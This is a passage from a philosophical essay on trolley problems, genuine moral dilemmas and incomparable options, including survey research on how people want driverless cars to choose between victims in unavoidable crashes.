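An author can always reply by ruling out the remaining options. Kohlberg could add that every bank and charity has refused, that the druggist will never change his mind, and that the woman will die tonight without the drug. Amy would then have to say whether Heinz may steal it, and we would learn something about her views on property and life that her first answer didn't reveal.

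This would suit Foot better than Kohlberg. Foot wanted to know why we judge two cases differently, while Kohlberg wanted to know how well people reason about moral problems, and people who do this well often notice options others miss. An interviewer who rules out every new suggestion can't measure that ability, and one who treats the suggestions as immature penalises it.

### Moral problems as design problems

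Caroline Whitbeck, an American philosopher who writes about engineering, thinks looking for options is a large part of moral life. In *Ethics as Design*, Whitbeck (2011) argues that people with a moral problem have to devise possible responses as well as evaluate them. *The Moral Designer* traces the idea to her 1998 book on engineering ethics, where she rejects treating moral problems as rational decision problems and compares them to engineering design problems.

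In one of Whitbeck's examples, your supervisor tells you to pour a regulated toxic substance down the drain, which is illegal and could harm people. A survey might ask whether you should obey or refuse. Refusing is clearly better, but you would still have to decide what to do next. Whitbeck says you should check whether your supervisor knows that the substance is regulated. If not, pointing it out may solve the problem. If so, you need a plan for disposing of the substance safely and for dealing with a supervisor who knowingly gives illegal orders.

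An engineer who has to get traffic across a river can usually think of several good bridges, and no calculation will show that only one of them is correct. If moral problems are similar, "What exactly should you do about the toxic waste?" may have several good answers and no single best one. But some answers are still wrong, and the only correct answer to "May you pour it down the drain?" is no.

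Whitbeck's argument is therefore a good reason not to teach ethics only through two-option cases, but a poor reason to reject those cases. She accepts that evaluating options is part of the work. Someone who has thought of six ways to deal with the waste still has to judge which are permissible, and may need to compare them two at a time.

### Thomson's third option

In her 2008 article "Turning the Trolley", Thomson added an option that doesn't dissolve the conflict. A bystander can throw a switch to the right, sending the trolley onto a track where it will kill one workman, or to the left, sending it onto the track where he is standing, where it will kill him. If he does nothing, it will kill five. Thomson used this case to argue that her own verdict on Switch had been wrong. Kamm and Shaver (2011) both set out her argument in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*.

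1. If you want to do a good deed and can pay for it yourself, you may not make somebody else pay instead, other things being equal. For example, if you want to give to Oxfam but would rather keep your money, you may not steal somebody else's and send that.
2. A bystander who turns the trolley to the right makes the workman pay with his life, although the bystander could pay with his own. So he may not turn it to the right.
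3. The bystander has no duty to die for five strangers. So he needn't turn the trolley to the left either, and may let the five die.
4. If we take away the left-hand track, we are back to Switch. A bystander who wouldn't have killed himself to save the five can't "decently regard himself as entitled" to make the workman die for them. So he may not turn the trolley.
5. A bystander who would have killed himself is an altruist, but the workman may not be one, and has no duty to be. He hasn't agreed to die, and the bystander may let the five die. So this bystander may not turn the trolley either.

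Thomson concludes that nobody may turn the trolley in Switch, since every bystander either would or wouldn't have sacrificed himself. If she is right, the trolley problem as she defined it in 1985 disappears, because the problem was to explain why the bystander may turn the trolley. Switch also stops being a counterexample to Foot's view that killing one is worse than letting five die. Thomson still thinks the driver in Driver must turn, because otherwise he will kill five people himself.

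Thomson accepts that the bystander in Switch has only two options, so she isn't calling the case a false dilemma. She claims that people who compare it with the three-option case will see that they answered Switch wrongly.

### Kamm, Shaver and FitzPatrick

Kamm objects that a verdict about three options may not hold for two. You may not kill a murderer if you could stop him by shooting him in the leg, but you may if killing him is the only way to stop the murder. Thomson could answer that the leg shot matters because you ought to take it, whereas her bystander doesn't have to kill himself, so having that option shouldn't matter.

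Kamm replies that an option can matter even if nobody takes it. When you have to choose between yourself and a stranger, perhaps you must treat the stranger as you treat yourself, or at least give both of you an equal chance of surviving. This demand doesn't arise in Switch, where you can't turn the trolley onto yourself. So somebody could agree with Thomson about the three-option case and still think the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley.

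(Tossing a coin between the bystander and the workman would be a fourth option. According to Shaver, Thomson rejects it because it isn't fair to impose an even chance of death on someone in order to do what you have no duty to do.)

Kamm also rejects the first premise, arguing that imposing a burden on somebody is different from demanding that they volunteer to bear it. A government may sometimes conscript people who have no duty to enlist. Her closest parallel to Switch is a case where you can put a shield around the five, but the trolley will bounce off it and kill one other person. Kamm thinks you may put up the shield, even if you would have refused to if the trolley were going to bounce towards you instead.

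If Kamm is right about the shield, the fifth step is doubtful as well as the first, since the person the trolley hits hasn't agreed to die. Thomson could say that putting up a shield isn't killing in the way that steering a trolley into somebody is. But then her objection to turning the trolley would depend on how the bystander causes the death rather than on who ought to bear the burden of the rescue. Kamm adds that the one person may send the trolley back if he can, so on her view an act can be permissible even though its victim may resist it.

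Shaver mainly objects to the fourth step, arguing that people with flawed characters can still do the right thing. Suppose you could save five people by letting something blacken your toenail, and you refuse. You can't then decently consider yourself entitled to blacken somebody else's. But if that is the only way left to save the five, Shaver thinks you must do it. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft may be a hypocrite to introduce one, but whether the country should have a draft doesn't depend on his past.

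Shaver points out another odd consequence of the fourth step, which is that a bystander disqualified only by his unwillingness to die could hand the switch to someone willing to die. The fifth step is meant to stop that person from turning the trolley, but it relies only on the workman's lack of consent, so Thomson could have used it without mentioning a third option. Shaver thinks the fifth step fails by itself, because everyone who approved of turning the trolley in Switch already knew that the workman hadn't agreed to die, and thought five deaths were worse.

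William FitzPatrick had made a similar objection in 2009. Shaver reports that he also argued that verdicts about people who impose the burden of their good deeds on others don't carry over to Switch, where the death is a side effect of diverting a threat. If Thomson relies instead on a duty to respect the workman as an equal, FitzPatrick thinks we can understand respect in a way that doesn't forbid turning the trolley. Shaver replies on Thomson's behalf that she needs neither the comparisons nor the duty, because she can appeal to our agreement about the three-option case. But Kamm and Shaver both disagree with her about that case, because they think the bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman even when he could turn it onto himself.

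Thomson's argument doesn't seem strong enough to overturn the usual verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley, though it may embarrass people who would turn it without much thought. Kamm notices that the embarrassment doesn't depend on a third option. Suppose turning the trolley would harm nobody on the tracks but would break the bystander's back, and he permissibly refuses. We could still ask him how he can decently turn it in the case where doing so would kill a stranger.

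### Unger's four options

The American philosopher Peter Unger lengthened the list further in 1996. *Off Her Trolley?* (Norcross, 2008) describes his case, in which a trolley is heading towards six people and you have four options.

| Option | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Do nothing | The trolley kills the six |
| 2. Turn the trolley onto a side track | It kills three other people |
| 3. Send a second trolley into its path | The six live, but the second trolley's two passengers die |
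| 4. Steer a large man on motorised roller skates into its path by remote control | The six live, but the man dies |

Option 4 is much like Footbridge. Unger claimed that most people who see the whole list think option 4 is permissible, while most who see only options 1 and 4 think they must do nothing. Yet people in both groups say that options 2 and 3 make no difference to whether they may use the large man.

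Norcross tried this in several of his classes. He sent a random half of the students out of the room and gave the others all four options. Between 75 and 85 per cent of them thought option 4 was at least permissible. He then called in the other half and gave them only options 1 and 4. In every class but one, between 65 and 75 per cent of this second group thought they had to do nothing. In the remaining class, a slight majority thought they could use the man. All the students in both halves denied that the two middle options mattered.

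If the middle options make no difference, using the man is either permissible with both lists or wrong with both, so the two majorities can't both be right. It is hard to see how the chance to kill two or three people could make it permissible to kill a different person, though one could say that the options do matter and the students were mistaken.

Unger's case doesn't show which list misleads people. The short one may make readers concentrate on the man and forget the six, as Unger's supporters suspect. Or the long one may encourage readers to rank the options by the number of deaths, which makes killing one person look good by comparison. A critic who says that two-option lists distort our judgement therefore can't assume that longer lists correct it. Norcross agrees with Unger that option 4 is permissible, but uses the experiment only to show how fragile such judgements are.

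### The Moral Machine

The largest survey to use two-option lists is about driverless cars. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that shows visitors a car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors click the outcome they prefer. The website collected 39.61 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

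The accidents varied in nine ways, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Several of these usually changed at once, so a visitor might have to choose whether to kill three passengers of different ages or two elderly men and a woman crossing on a red light. Awad and colleagues estimated statistically how much each factor affected the choices. They found that the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. If one side or the other always dies, this means that visitors chose to spare the young about three times in four.

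The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for saving women, fit people and high-status people were weaker. Awad and colleagues pointed out that the preference for the young conflicts with rules proposed by a German ethics commission in 2017, which prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors had no way to say that a car should ignore these features. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each feature. Half could choose only which group to kill, while the others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7 per cent of those without the equal option saved the women,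 while 97.9 per cent of those with it chose equal treatment.

These results are compatible. When people have to pick one group, even a faint preference for saving women will decide their answer, and if nearly everybody shares that preference, the results will look like a strong consensus. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might have revealed a racial bias, but they wouldn't have shown that people wanted cars to discriminate by race.

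The third option may have been popular partly because it didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it for 843 other Americans, who could now say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans chose a car that considered only such things as how many people would die over one that also considered who those people were.

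In a published reply, Awad and colleagues argued that wording still affected the answers. They suggested that the third option could just as accurately say that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive than treating their lives equally. When Bigman and Gray mentioned killing, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also pointed out that Moral Machine visitors who thought age was irrelevant could have ignored it. If enough had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared.

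Further evidence came from a page that visitors could open after judging thirteen accidents. It had a slider for each factor, and the middle position meant that the factor shouldn't count. Among the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, the middle was the most common position for sex and fitness, but not for age, where most people still favoured the young. Status was the only factor where the slider positions clearly differed from the earlier choices. Visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the accidents, but when they used the sliders, they preferred to treat everyone the same.

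The website started each slider at its estimate of the visitor's preference, which could have influenced where people left it. But Awad and colleagues got a similar pattern when they counted only the people who had moved the slider in question. So the two-option format seems to have misrepresented what people thought about status and kept them from saying outright that a feature shouldn't count, but it doesn't seem to have created the preference for saving children.

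### What equal treatment tells a car to do

If a car is about to hit either a man or a woman, it will hit one of them, even if its programmers want to treat both equally. The Moral Machine's list may therefore have included everything the car could do in that accident. But it left out equal treatment as a policy. A programmer who writes rules for thousands of cars can choose one that makes no reference to sex.

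In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that even this policy is incomplete. They prefer to call it impartiality. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they define this as not letting certain considerations influence a decision. An impartial car ignores who the victims are, but it still needs a rule for choosing between them. It could always stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between staying and swerving. Of these impartial rules, only random choice gives both people an equal chance of surviving each time, whereas a car that always stays on course will certainly kill the woman if she is standing in front of it.

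Some accidents need more than one rule. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A car that always stays on course will kill both, and one that chooses at random among the three directions has a one in three chance of doing so. Paulo and colleagues suggest first excluding the option that kills both and then choosing at random between the other two.

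Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people to choose between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each participant saw each pair three times, with a different impartial rule as the third option. The options stated who would die, so participants could see that the impartial options would also kill people. Participants chose the impartial option 76.1 per cent of the time when it was to stay on course, 67.0 per cent when it was to choose at random and 61.1 per cent when it was to alternate. The researchers think staying on course was the most popular because it doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill someone.

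The pair of victims made a larger difference than the rule. The table compares the results with those of Bigman and Gray's second study.

| Feature the car would ignore | Chose to ignore it, Bigman and Gray | Chose an impartial rule, Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

In Bigman and Gray's first study, where the third option didn't mention killing, 77.3 per cent wanted the car to treat young and old equally. When Paulo and colleagues named a rule and its victims, a majority preferred to save the child. The samples differ, so the wording may not explain the whole drop in support for equal treatment, and Paulo and colleagues warn that the studies are hard to compare. Still, people fairly clearly want cars to ignore sex, while their views on age are much less clear. Adding a third option improved the surveys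 but didn't reveal one settled preference that the two-option version had hidden.

### Keeling on driverless cars

Some critics think we shouldn't ask trolley questions about cars, because a real car will have better options. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes one such argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A car moving slowly enough to choose its victims is unlikely to face a trolley-style dilemma, and one moving too fast to avoid the accident probably won't have enough control to choose.

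Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that driverless cars will never face a trolley case, but argues that the cases can still be relevant. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and amount to its temperature. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law is still a good guide to the behavior of many real gases. Keeling thinks a trolley case can similarly reveal which features of an act matter morally, and that some of those features will also be present in real accidents.

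One of Keeling's examples tests the belief that a car should simply cause as little harm as possible. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, he will slide into the crowd and kill several people. If it accelerates into him, he will die, but the crowd will be safe. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, although more people will die. If so, minimising harm can't be all that matters, and designers have a reason to care whether a car kills people or allows them to die.

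Other critics object, much as Fried does, that real cars have to deal with risks. Keeling answers that a car can't compare risky options until somebody has decided what makes an outcome better or worse, and that trolley cases help with this decision. They may, but Keeling's motorcyclist case doesn't show how much worse killing is than letting die, which a designer would need to know to weigh a risk of one against a risk of the other.

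Keeling concedes that trolley cases can't supply the whole answer, because they leave out who caused the accident and whether a manufacturer owes its passengers special protection. He also accepts that it is a mistake to build a program that calculates whom to hit from a list of possible victims, partly because a real car won't have such a list. He would rather have philosophers work out what matters in a collision and engineers take this into account when designing the car.

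Himmelreich also argues that a trolley case involves one person's choice, whereas society needs a compromise that people with different values can accept. Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept the rules for driverless cars, but denies that public acceptance is enough to make them right. If most people wanted cars to follow an immoral rule, its immorality would still be a reason to reject it. Even if a well-designed survey found that nearly everyone wanted cars to save children before pensioners, the German commission could be right to forbid that rule.

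## Cases with no right answer

Some philosophers think that a dilemma can list every option available to the agent and still not include exactly one that the agent ought to take. The question "Which ought you to do?" would then have no single correct answer, and adding another track to the case wouldn't give it one.

### Genuine moral dilemmas

Philosophers often use "moral dilemma" more narrowly than people who apply it to almost any hard choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines it as a situation in which morality requires an agent to do each of two things, the agent can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The last condition excludes cases like Plato's example of a friend who lends you a weapon, goes out of his mind and asks for it back. You ought to return what you borrow, but protecting people from harm is clearly more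 important here. Agamemnon's situation in Aeschylus's play is a more plausible dilemma. He ought to lead the Greek troops to Troy and ought to save his daughter, but he can't do both.

Defenders of dilemmas sometimes challenge their opponents to say what Agamemnon ought to do and why. If nobody can, this shows only that the question is hard, because one of his duties may still be stronger than the other.

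The best-known argument against genuine dilemmas is that they lead to a contradiction. In the table, O means "you ought to" and C means "you can".

| Line | In words | In symbols | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You ought to do A | OA | The dilemma |
| 2 | You ought to do B | OB | The dilemma |
| 3 | You can't do both | ¬C(A & B) | The dilemma |
| 4 | If you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both | (OA & OB) → O(A & B) | The agglomeration principle |
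| 5 | If you ought to do something, you can do it | OX → CX | "Ought" implies "can" |
| 6 | You ought to do both | O(A & B) | Lines 1, 2 and 4 |
| 7 | It is not true that you ought to do both | ¬O(A & B) | Lines 3 and 5 |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the first five lines must be false.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration in a 1965 essay, "Ethical Consistency". On his view, Agamemnon ought to lead the troops and ought to save his daughter, but it doesn't follow that he ought to do both. This lets Williams keep the principle that "ought" implies "can", since Agamemnon can do either one. (Others, including E. J. Lemmon, gave up that principle instead.) Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with Williams about moral conflict but thinks he went too far in rejecting every use of agglomeration. If you ought to feed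 the cat and ought to lock the door, then surely you ought to do both. Beirlaen allows the inference only when it is compatible with "ought" implies "can", which preserves it in ordinary cases like this one without bringing back the contradiction.

A second argument doesn't use agglomeration. If you ought to do B, and doing B rules out doing A, then it seems that you ought not to do A. But in a dilemma you also ought to do A, so A is both required and forbidden, which most people who study the logic of obligation consider impossible. Defenders of dilemmas usually reply that we can't always infer that you ought to do whatever your duty involves. You ought to bandage the victim of a robbery, which you can do only if there has been a robbery, but it doesn't follow that there ought to have been one. The inference seems much more plausible in Agamemnon's case than in the victim's, though, and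 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this argument as the more secure of the two.

The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus was more concerned with the charge that a moral code must be inconsistent if it leads to dilemmas. Greenspan (1983) describes her example of a doctor with two patients who need him equally. He ought to save each, but can't save both. Marcus accepts lines 1 to 3 and says the doctor's dilemma is real. But she counts a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. In a world where no two patients ever needed the doctor at once, he could always obey the rule, so the rule is consistent.

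The code is consistent by Marcus's definition, but a contradiction can still be derived. Anyone who accepts her description of the doctor still has to give up agglomeration or the principle that "ought" implies "can". Her definition is also little help to a defence lawyer who must both keep a client's secrets and tell the court that the client has lied.

Alan Donagan, a philosopher who defended absolute moral rules, denied that lines 1 and 2 could both be true of an innocent person in the situation that line 3 describes. He thought each rule contains unstated conditions, and that the apparent conflicts between rules disappear once we state them. This solution does not require rejecting either principle. But Donagan made an exception for people who cause their own predicament, as Thomas Aquinas had done in the thirteenth century.

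### Trapped by an earlier wrong

A man who knowingly makes two incompatible promises will break one of them whatever he does. Aquinas would call him perplexed *secundum quid*, meaning that he is trapped only because he did something wrong earlier. Someone trapped through no fault of his own would be perplexed *simpliciter*, which Aquinas thought never happens. Mann, reviewing M. V. Dougherty's book *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*, compares the first kind of person to a criminal mammal, which can exist, and the second to a reptilian mammal, which can't.

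Aquinas therefore has to find a permissible option for anyone who is blameless. A priest at mass has a duty to finish the wine in the chalice, but suppose somebody has poisoned it. Drinking it would be suicide, or else an attempt to force God to perform a miracle. Aquinas concludes that the priest has no duty to finish poisoned wine, which is the sort of unstated condition Donagan had in mind.

The case of the biblical warrior Jephthah is more difficult. He vowed that if God gave him victory, he would sacrifice the first creature he saw when he got home, which turned out to be his daughter. Aquinas implies in one article of the *Summa theologiae* that Jephthah shouldn't keep the vow, and says in the next that people must keep every vow. Mann thinks that neither Aquinas nor Dougherty fully deals with this. Aquinas also doesn't seem to have said whether a person trapped by his own wrongdoing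 always has a permissible way out. By the time of Johannes Capreolus, who died in 1444, Aquinas's followers were saying on his behalf that there always is one.

The followers' view fits the derivation better. Nothing in the table depends on whose fault it is that the agent can't do both, so the contradiction follows whether or not the agent is to blame. Someone who accepts both principles should therefore deny that the man with two promises ought to keep each of them. Perhaps he ought to keep the more important one and make it up to the other person, and his wrong was making the second promise. The philosopher Thomas Hill similarly argues that guilty people still need to know how to act rightly from now on.

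None of the five standard trolley cases involves an earlier wrong by the agent, but Kahn's variant of Switch does, because the agent put the five people on the track.

### Sophie's choice

Adding conditions to rules is a harder way to resolve a conflict when both demands come from the same rule. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. She has the same reason to save each child, so her reason to save one can't override her reason to save the other.

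Opponents of dilemmas reply that Sophie's only duty is to save one child or the other. We already think this way about some other cases. If two people are drowning and you can save either but not both, you do nothing wrong by saving only one. On this view, lines 1 and 2 are both false of Sophie, because she has no duty to save either child in particular.

The reply is less convincing if we think of Sophie as condemning a child to death. Her choice then looks like a prohibition dilemma, in which every available act is wrong. Some philosophers think the logic of obligation rules out conflicting duties to act but allows prohibition dilemmas.

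Williams and Marcus also appeal to moral residue, the guilt or remorse that remains after such a choice. Whichever child Sophie saves, she will feel terrible guilt about the other, and we would think there was something wrong with her if she didn't. *Moral dilemmas* (Nair 2015) summarises the argument. Guilt is appropriate only if you ought to have acted otherwise, and in some hard choices it is appropriate whatever you do. So in those cases you fail to do something you ought to have done.

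One objection is that the argument assumes its conclusion. Feeling guilty involves believing that you did wrong, while regret doesn't. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain, but she needn't think she did wrong. Both sides agree that Sophie should feel something dreadful, but insisting that she should feel guilt already assumes that she did wrong.

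Guilt can also be natural in people who have done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a careful driver, Bill, who kills a seven-year-old boy when the boy's sled skids under his car. Bill isn't to blame, but we would be disturbed if he calmly said he had nothing to feel guilty about. A passer-by who turned the trolley in Switch might lie awake for months, and that wouldn't show that she had done wrong either. Together the objections seem to show that moral residue can't establish that a dilemma is genuine.

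### Options that nobody can rank

"Which ought you to do?" can also lack a right answer because neither option is better. If the options are exactly equal, you may presumably do either. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives his example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable.

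The same test applies to Sophie's choice. Suppose the guard adds that one of the children may keep his coat if she picks him. It is better for him to live with a coat than without one, but it would be grotesque to say that the coat settles which child she ought to save. So even in the standard example of a symmetrical dilemma, the options may not be equal in the way two ten-pound notes are.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, agrees with Raz that options can be neither better, nor worse, nor equally good, but argues that some of these options are still comparable. In Chang's example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they aren't equally creative. A long series of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the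 two are comparable. Chang thinks that such a small change in one respect can't make comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, Chang concludes that there must be a fourth, which she calls being "on a par".

This argument looks suspiciously like the old one that a man can never go bald, because losing one hair never makes the difference. John Broome thinks such cases are vague, so that it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Other critics think that one career is better, or that they are equal, and we just can't tell. Chang replies to these critics that ignorance is a poor explanation when you know everything relevant about the options. You may know exactly how a cup of coffee and a cup of tea taste to you,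 and judge that neither tastes better and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee.

If the critics who blame ignorance are right, "Which ought you to do?" may have a correct answer that nobody knows. If Raz or Chang is right, the question may have no correct answer, though both options could still be permissible. Chang thinks we can justify a choice only between comparable options, which include conflicting duties that are on a par but not incomparable ones. Raz thinks we can choose reasonably even between incomparable options.

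### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) argues that, other things being equal, five people dying is no worse than one person dying. He therefore rejects the ranking of outcomes that seems easy in most trolley cases. Like Anscombe, he disagrees with Foot about the case in which a scarce drug could save either one patient or five others.

Taurek calls the one person David and first supposes that David owns the drug. Taurek thinks that David may use it to save himself. If somebody told David that five deaths would be worse than his own, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five, but not for David. Taurek then argues that if David may save himself, anybody else who owns the drug may save him too, unless they have a special obligation to the others.

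Taurek also refuses to add up losses. If five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. He would rescue five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they would be worth more to him, but he thinks it is a mistake to value people this way. If all six patients were strangers, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance of surviving. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

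For Taurek, none of the options offered is a correct answer to "Which group ought you to save?" Flipping a coin is an extra option, but he presents it mainly as what he would do, and his argument doesn't show that it would be wrong to simply save the five.

Parfit (1978) replies in *Innumerate Ethics* that David's permission is agent-relative, meaning that it lets David give priority to *his own* life. It doesn't follow that a stranger may give David's life the same priority. Perhaps you may keep your arm rather than give it up to save somebody's life. But if you could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without sacrificing anything yourself, most people would say that you ought to save the life. Taurek had considered this case and accepted that you may save the arm.

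Parfit also sees no reason why different people's losses can't be added together. Fifty headaches might be worse for one person than a single migraine, and fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total, even though nobody feels all of it. Taurek had said that people who always save the larger group don't show equal concern for everyone. Parfit answers that they do: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He grants that tossing a coin would give David a chance he otherwise wouldn't have, but thinks that saving five lives matters more.

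Parfit seems right that David's permission doesn't transfer to strangers, and this removes one of Taurek's main arguments. Parfit's closing line is less decisive, because Taurek also gives each person equal weight but denies that we should add the weights together.

### Switch, Footbridge and the least bad option

A critic who says that Switch has no right answer because it is a genuine dilemma would have to show that you do wrong whether you turn the trolley or leave it alone. Few moral theories imply this. Consequentialists think you must turn it, while people who think killing one is always worse than letting five die think you must not. Thomson held in 1985 that you may turn it, and in 2008 that you may not. If you may do either, the question "Which ought you to do?" has no right answer, but the answer to "May you turn the trolley?" is yes.

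The charge is weaker still against Footbridge, where nearly everyone thinks it permissible not to push, and most of the rest think it permissible to push. A critic's best hope is probably Lisa Tessman's view that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, because breaking them causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and no benefit can make up for. Tessman argues that such requirements can conflict, and the duty not to kill the large man could well be one of them. But the critic also needs a non-negotiable duty to save the five that holds even when the only way to save them is to push a man to his death.

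Taurek's view doesn't make Switch unanswerable either. If five deaths are no worse than one, saving the larger number is no reason to kill the workman, so presumably you should leave the switch alone. His view causes more trouble for Driver, where the driver kills somebody whichever way he steers. Taurek wrote only about whom to help, but if we can't add up losses when handing out a drug, it is hard to see why we could when steering a tram. The driver would then have no duty to steer towards the one, and might as well toss a coin. Most people who hear the case will find this a better reason to doubt Taurek than to doubt Foot's question.

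Driver is also the standard case that looks most like a prohibition dilemma. Someone who thinks that killing an innocent person is always wrong might say that both of the driver's options are wrong. Even so, steering towards the one is obviously less bad. Opponents and defenders of dilemmas would both steer that way, but they disagree about whether doing so is wrong. Opponents will say that the duty not to kill five must then override the duty not to kill one, so steering towards the one is right. Defenders will say that it is still wrong, even though the alternative is worse.

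According to Mann, medieval commentators on church law distrusted the advice to choose the lesser of two evils. They held that one option is always good, so nobody needs to choose an evil, and that the advice encourages people to think they sometimes may. For example, a man hiding a fugitive can avoid both lying and betrayal by saying nothing when an enemy asks where the fugitive is. But we can rank two wrongs without permitting either.

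The question "Which is least bad?" doesn't always have a single answer. If a trolley driver had to choose between two tracks with one man on each, neither option would be less bad than the other. Incomparable options can't be ranked, and Taurek would ask for whom the outcome is less bad. In *Sophie's Choice*, Sophie must choose which of her two children to save, and both will die if she refuses. Refusing is therefore the worst thing she can do, but that doesn't settle which child she should save.

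## Whether verdicts on far-fetched cases are evidence

Some people who dismiss a trolley case accept that it has a correct answer, but think our opinions about it are worthless as evidence. They can agree that the surgeon in Transplant would be acting wrongly and still deny that anyone's judgement about such a strange operation should change what we believe about killing.

The economist John Quiggin (2010), in *Moral philosophy, casuistry and the ethics of organ donation*, dislikes the term "thought experiment" because it suggests that verdicts are data a theory has to fit. He would rather adjust principles and verdicts to each other and treat neither as final. Several readers replied that moral philosophers already do this, and that John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium. But anyone who uses it still has to decide how much weight a verdict deserves. Another reader argued that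 our intuitions developed in a world where people don't know outcomes for certain, which is a reason to give less weight to verdicts on cases where the outcomes are stipulated to be certain.

The general argument behind such doubts has three premises.

1. We formed our moral judgement on ordinary cases.
2. Far-fetched cases lie outside that range.
3. Judgement is unreliable outside the range of cases on which people formed it.

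If all three are true, our verdicts on far-fetched cases are unreliable.

Jakob Elster's *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011) distinguishes two objections that people often confuse. Some critics say that moral principles are for guiding action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant to them. Others say that we can't judge such cases competently, and the three premises concern this second objection. Even if we could judge outlandish cases perfectly, they might still be irrelevant. As with impossible cases, their relevance depends on what the target belief covers.

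### Which cases lie outside the range

The first premise is roughly true, although most people also grow up on stories about wolves, wars and shipwrecks. But nobody has tested our judgement on ordinary cases and found that it works, as the premise may suggest. Someone who decides that a lie was justified never gets a result to check that judgement against, as a weather forecaster does the next day. We trust our judgement of ordinary lies largely because we have told them, been told them and argued about them. We have had much less of this practice with runaway trolleys.

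The second premise is true of some cases and doubtful for others. In her 1971 article on abortion, Thomson imagined seeds that drift through the air and grow into people if they take root in your carpet. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, asks whether these are people or only like people, and whether they mix with everyone else. Readers who answer differently may reach different verdicts. Dowding concludes that the more fantastic a story is, the less we can trust our reactions to it, and he cites Elster for the same point. Transplant isn't fantastic in this way, because although nobody has met an infallible surgeon, everyone knows what a surgeon, a patient and a murder are.

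The third premise is too strong as stated. People who learn to add with small numbers can add large ones they have never seen before. One of Quiggin's readers compared extreme cases to stress tests and mentioned an old puzzle in which a snail climbs three feet up a well each day and slips back two each night. If the well is 30 feet deep, the snail gets out on day 28, because it starts that day at 27 feet and climbs three more. Assuming a gain of one foot a day gives day 30 instead. That assumption works until the last day, and we find the mistake by looking at the unusual case.

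We can be sure about the snail because we can do the arithmetic. Nobody can check our verdict on Transplant that way, but this doesn't show that the verdict is wrong. The critic still has to explain how our judgement would go wrong in that case.

### Hare's two levels

R. M. Hare introduced the idea of two levels of moral thinking in 1963 and developed it fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), according to the profile *Richard M Hare*. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles, such as not stealing, and feel bad when we break them. At the critical level, we choose those principles by working out which ones would do the most good if people had them. Intuitions have no authority at the critical level, because they are what we are assessing.

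Hare can therefore answer Transplant whether or not the case is realistic. If it is about a real hospital, where transplants can fail and patients can become frightened, a utilitarian can condemn the operation too. If the case excludes these dangers, killing the man may be the right act, but our horror at it comes from a principle suited to real hospitals. On Hare's view, opponents of utilitarianism may use fantastic cases or appeal to intuition, but not both at once.

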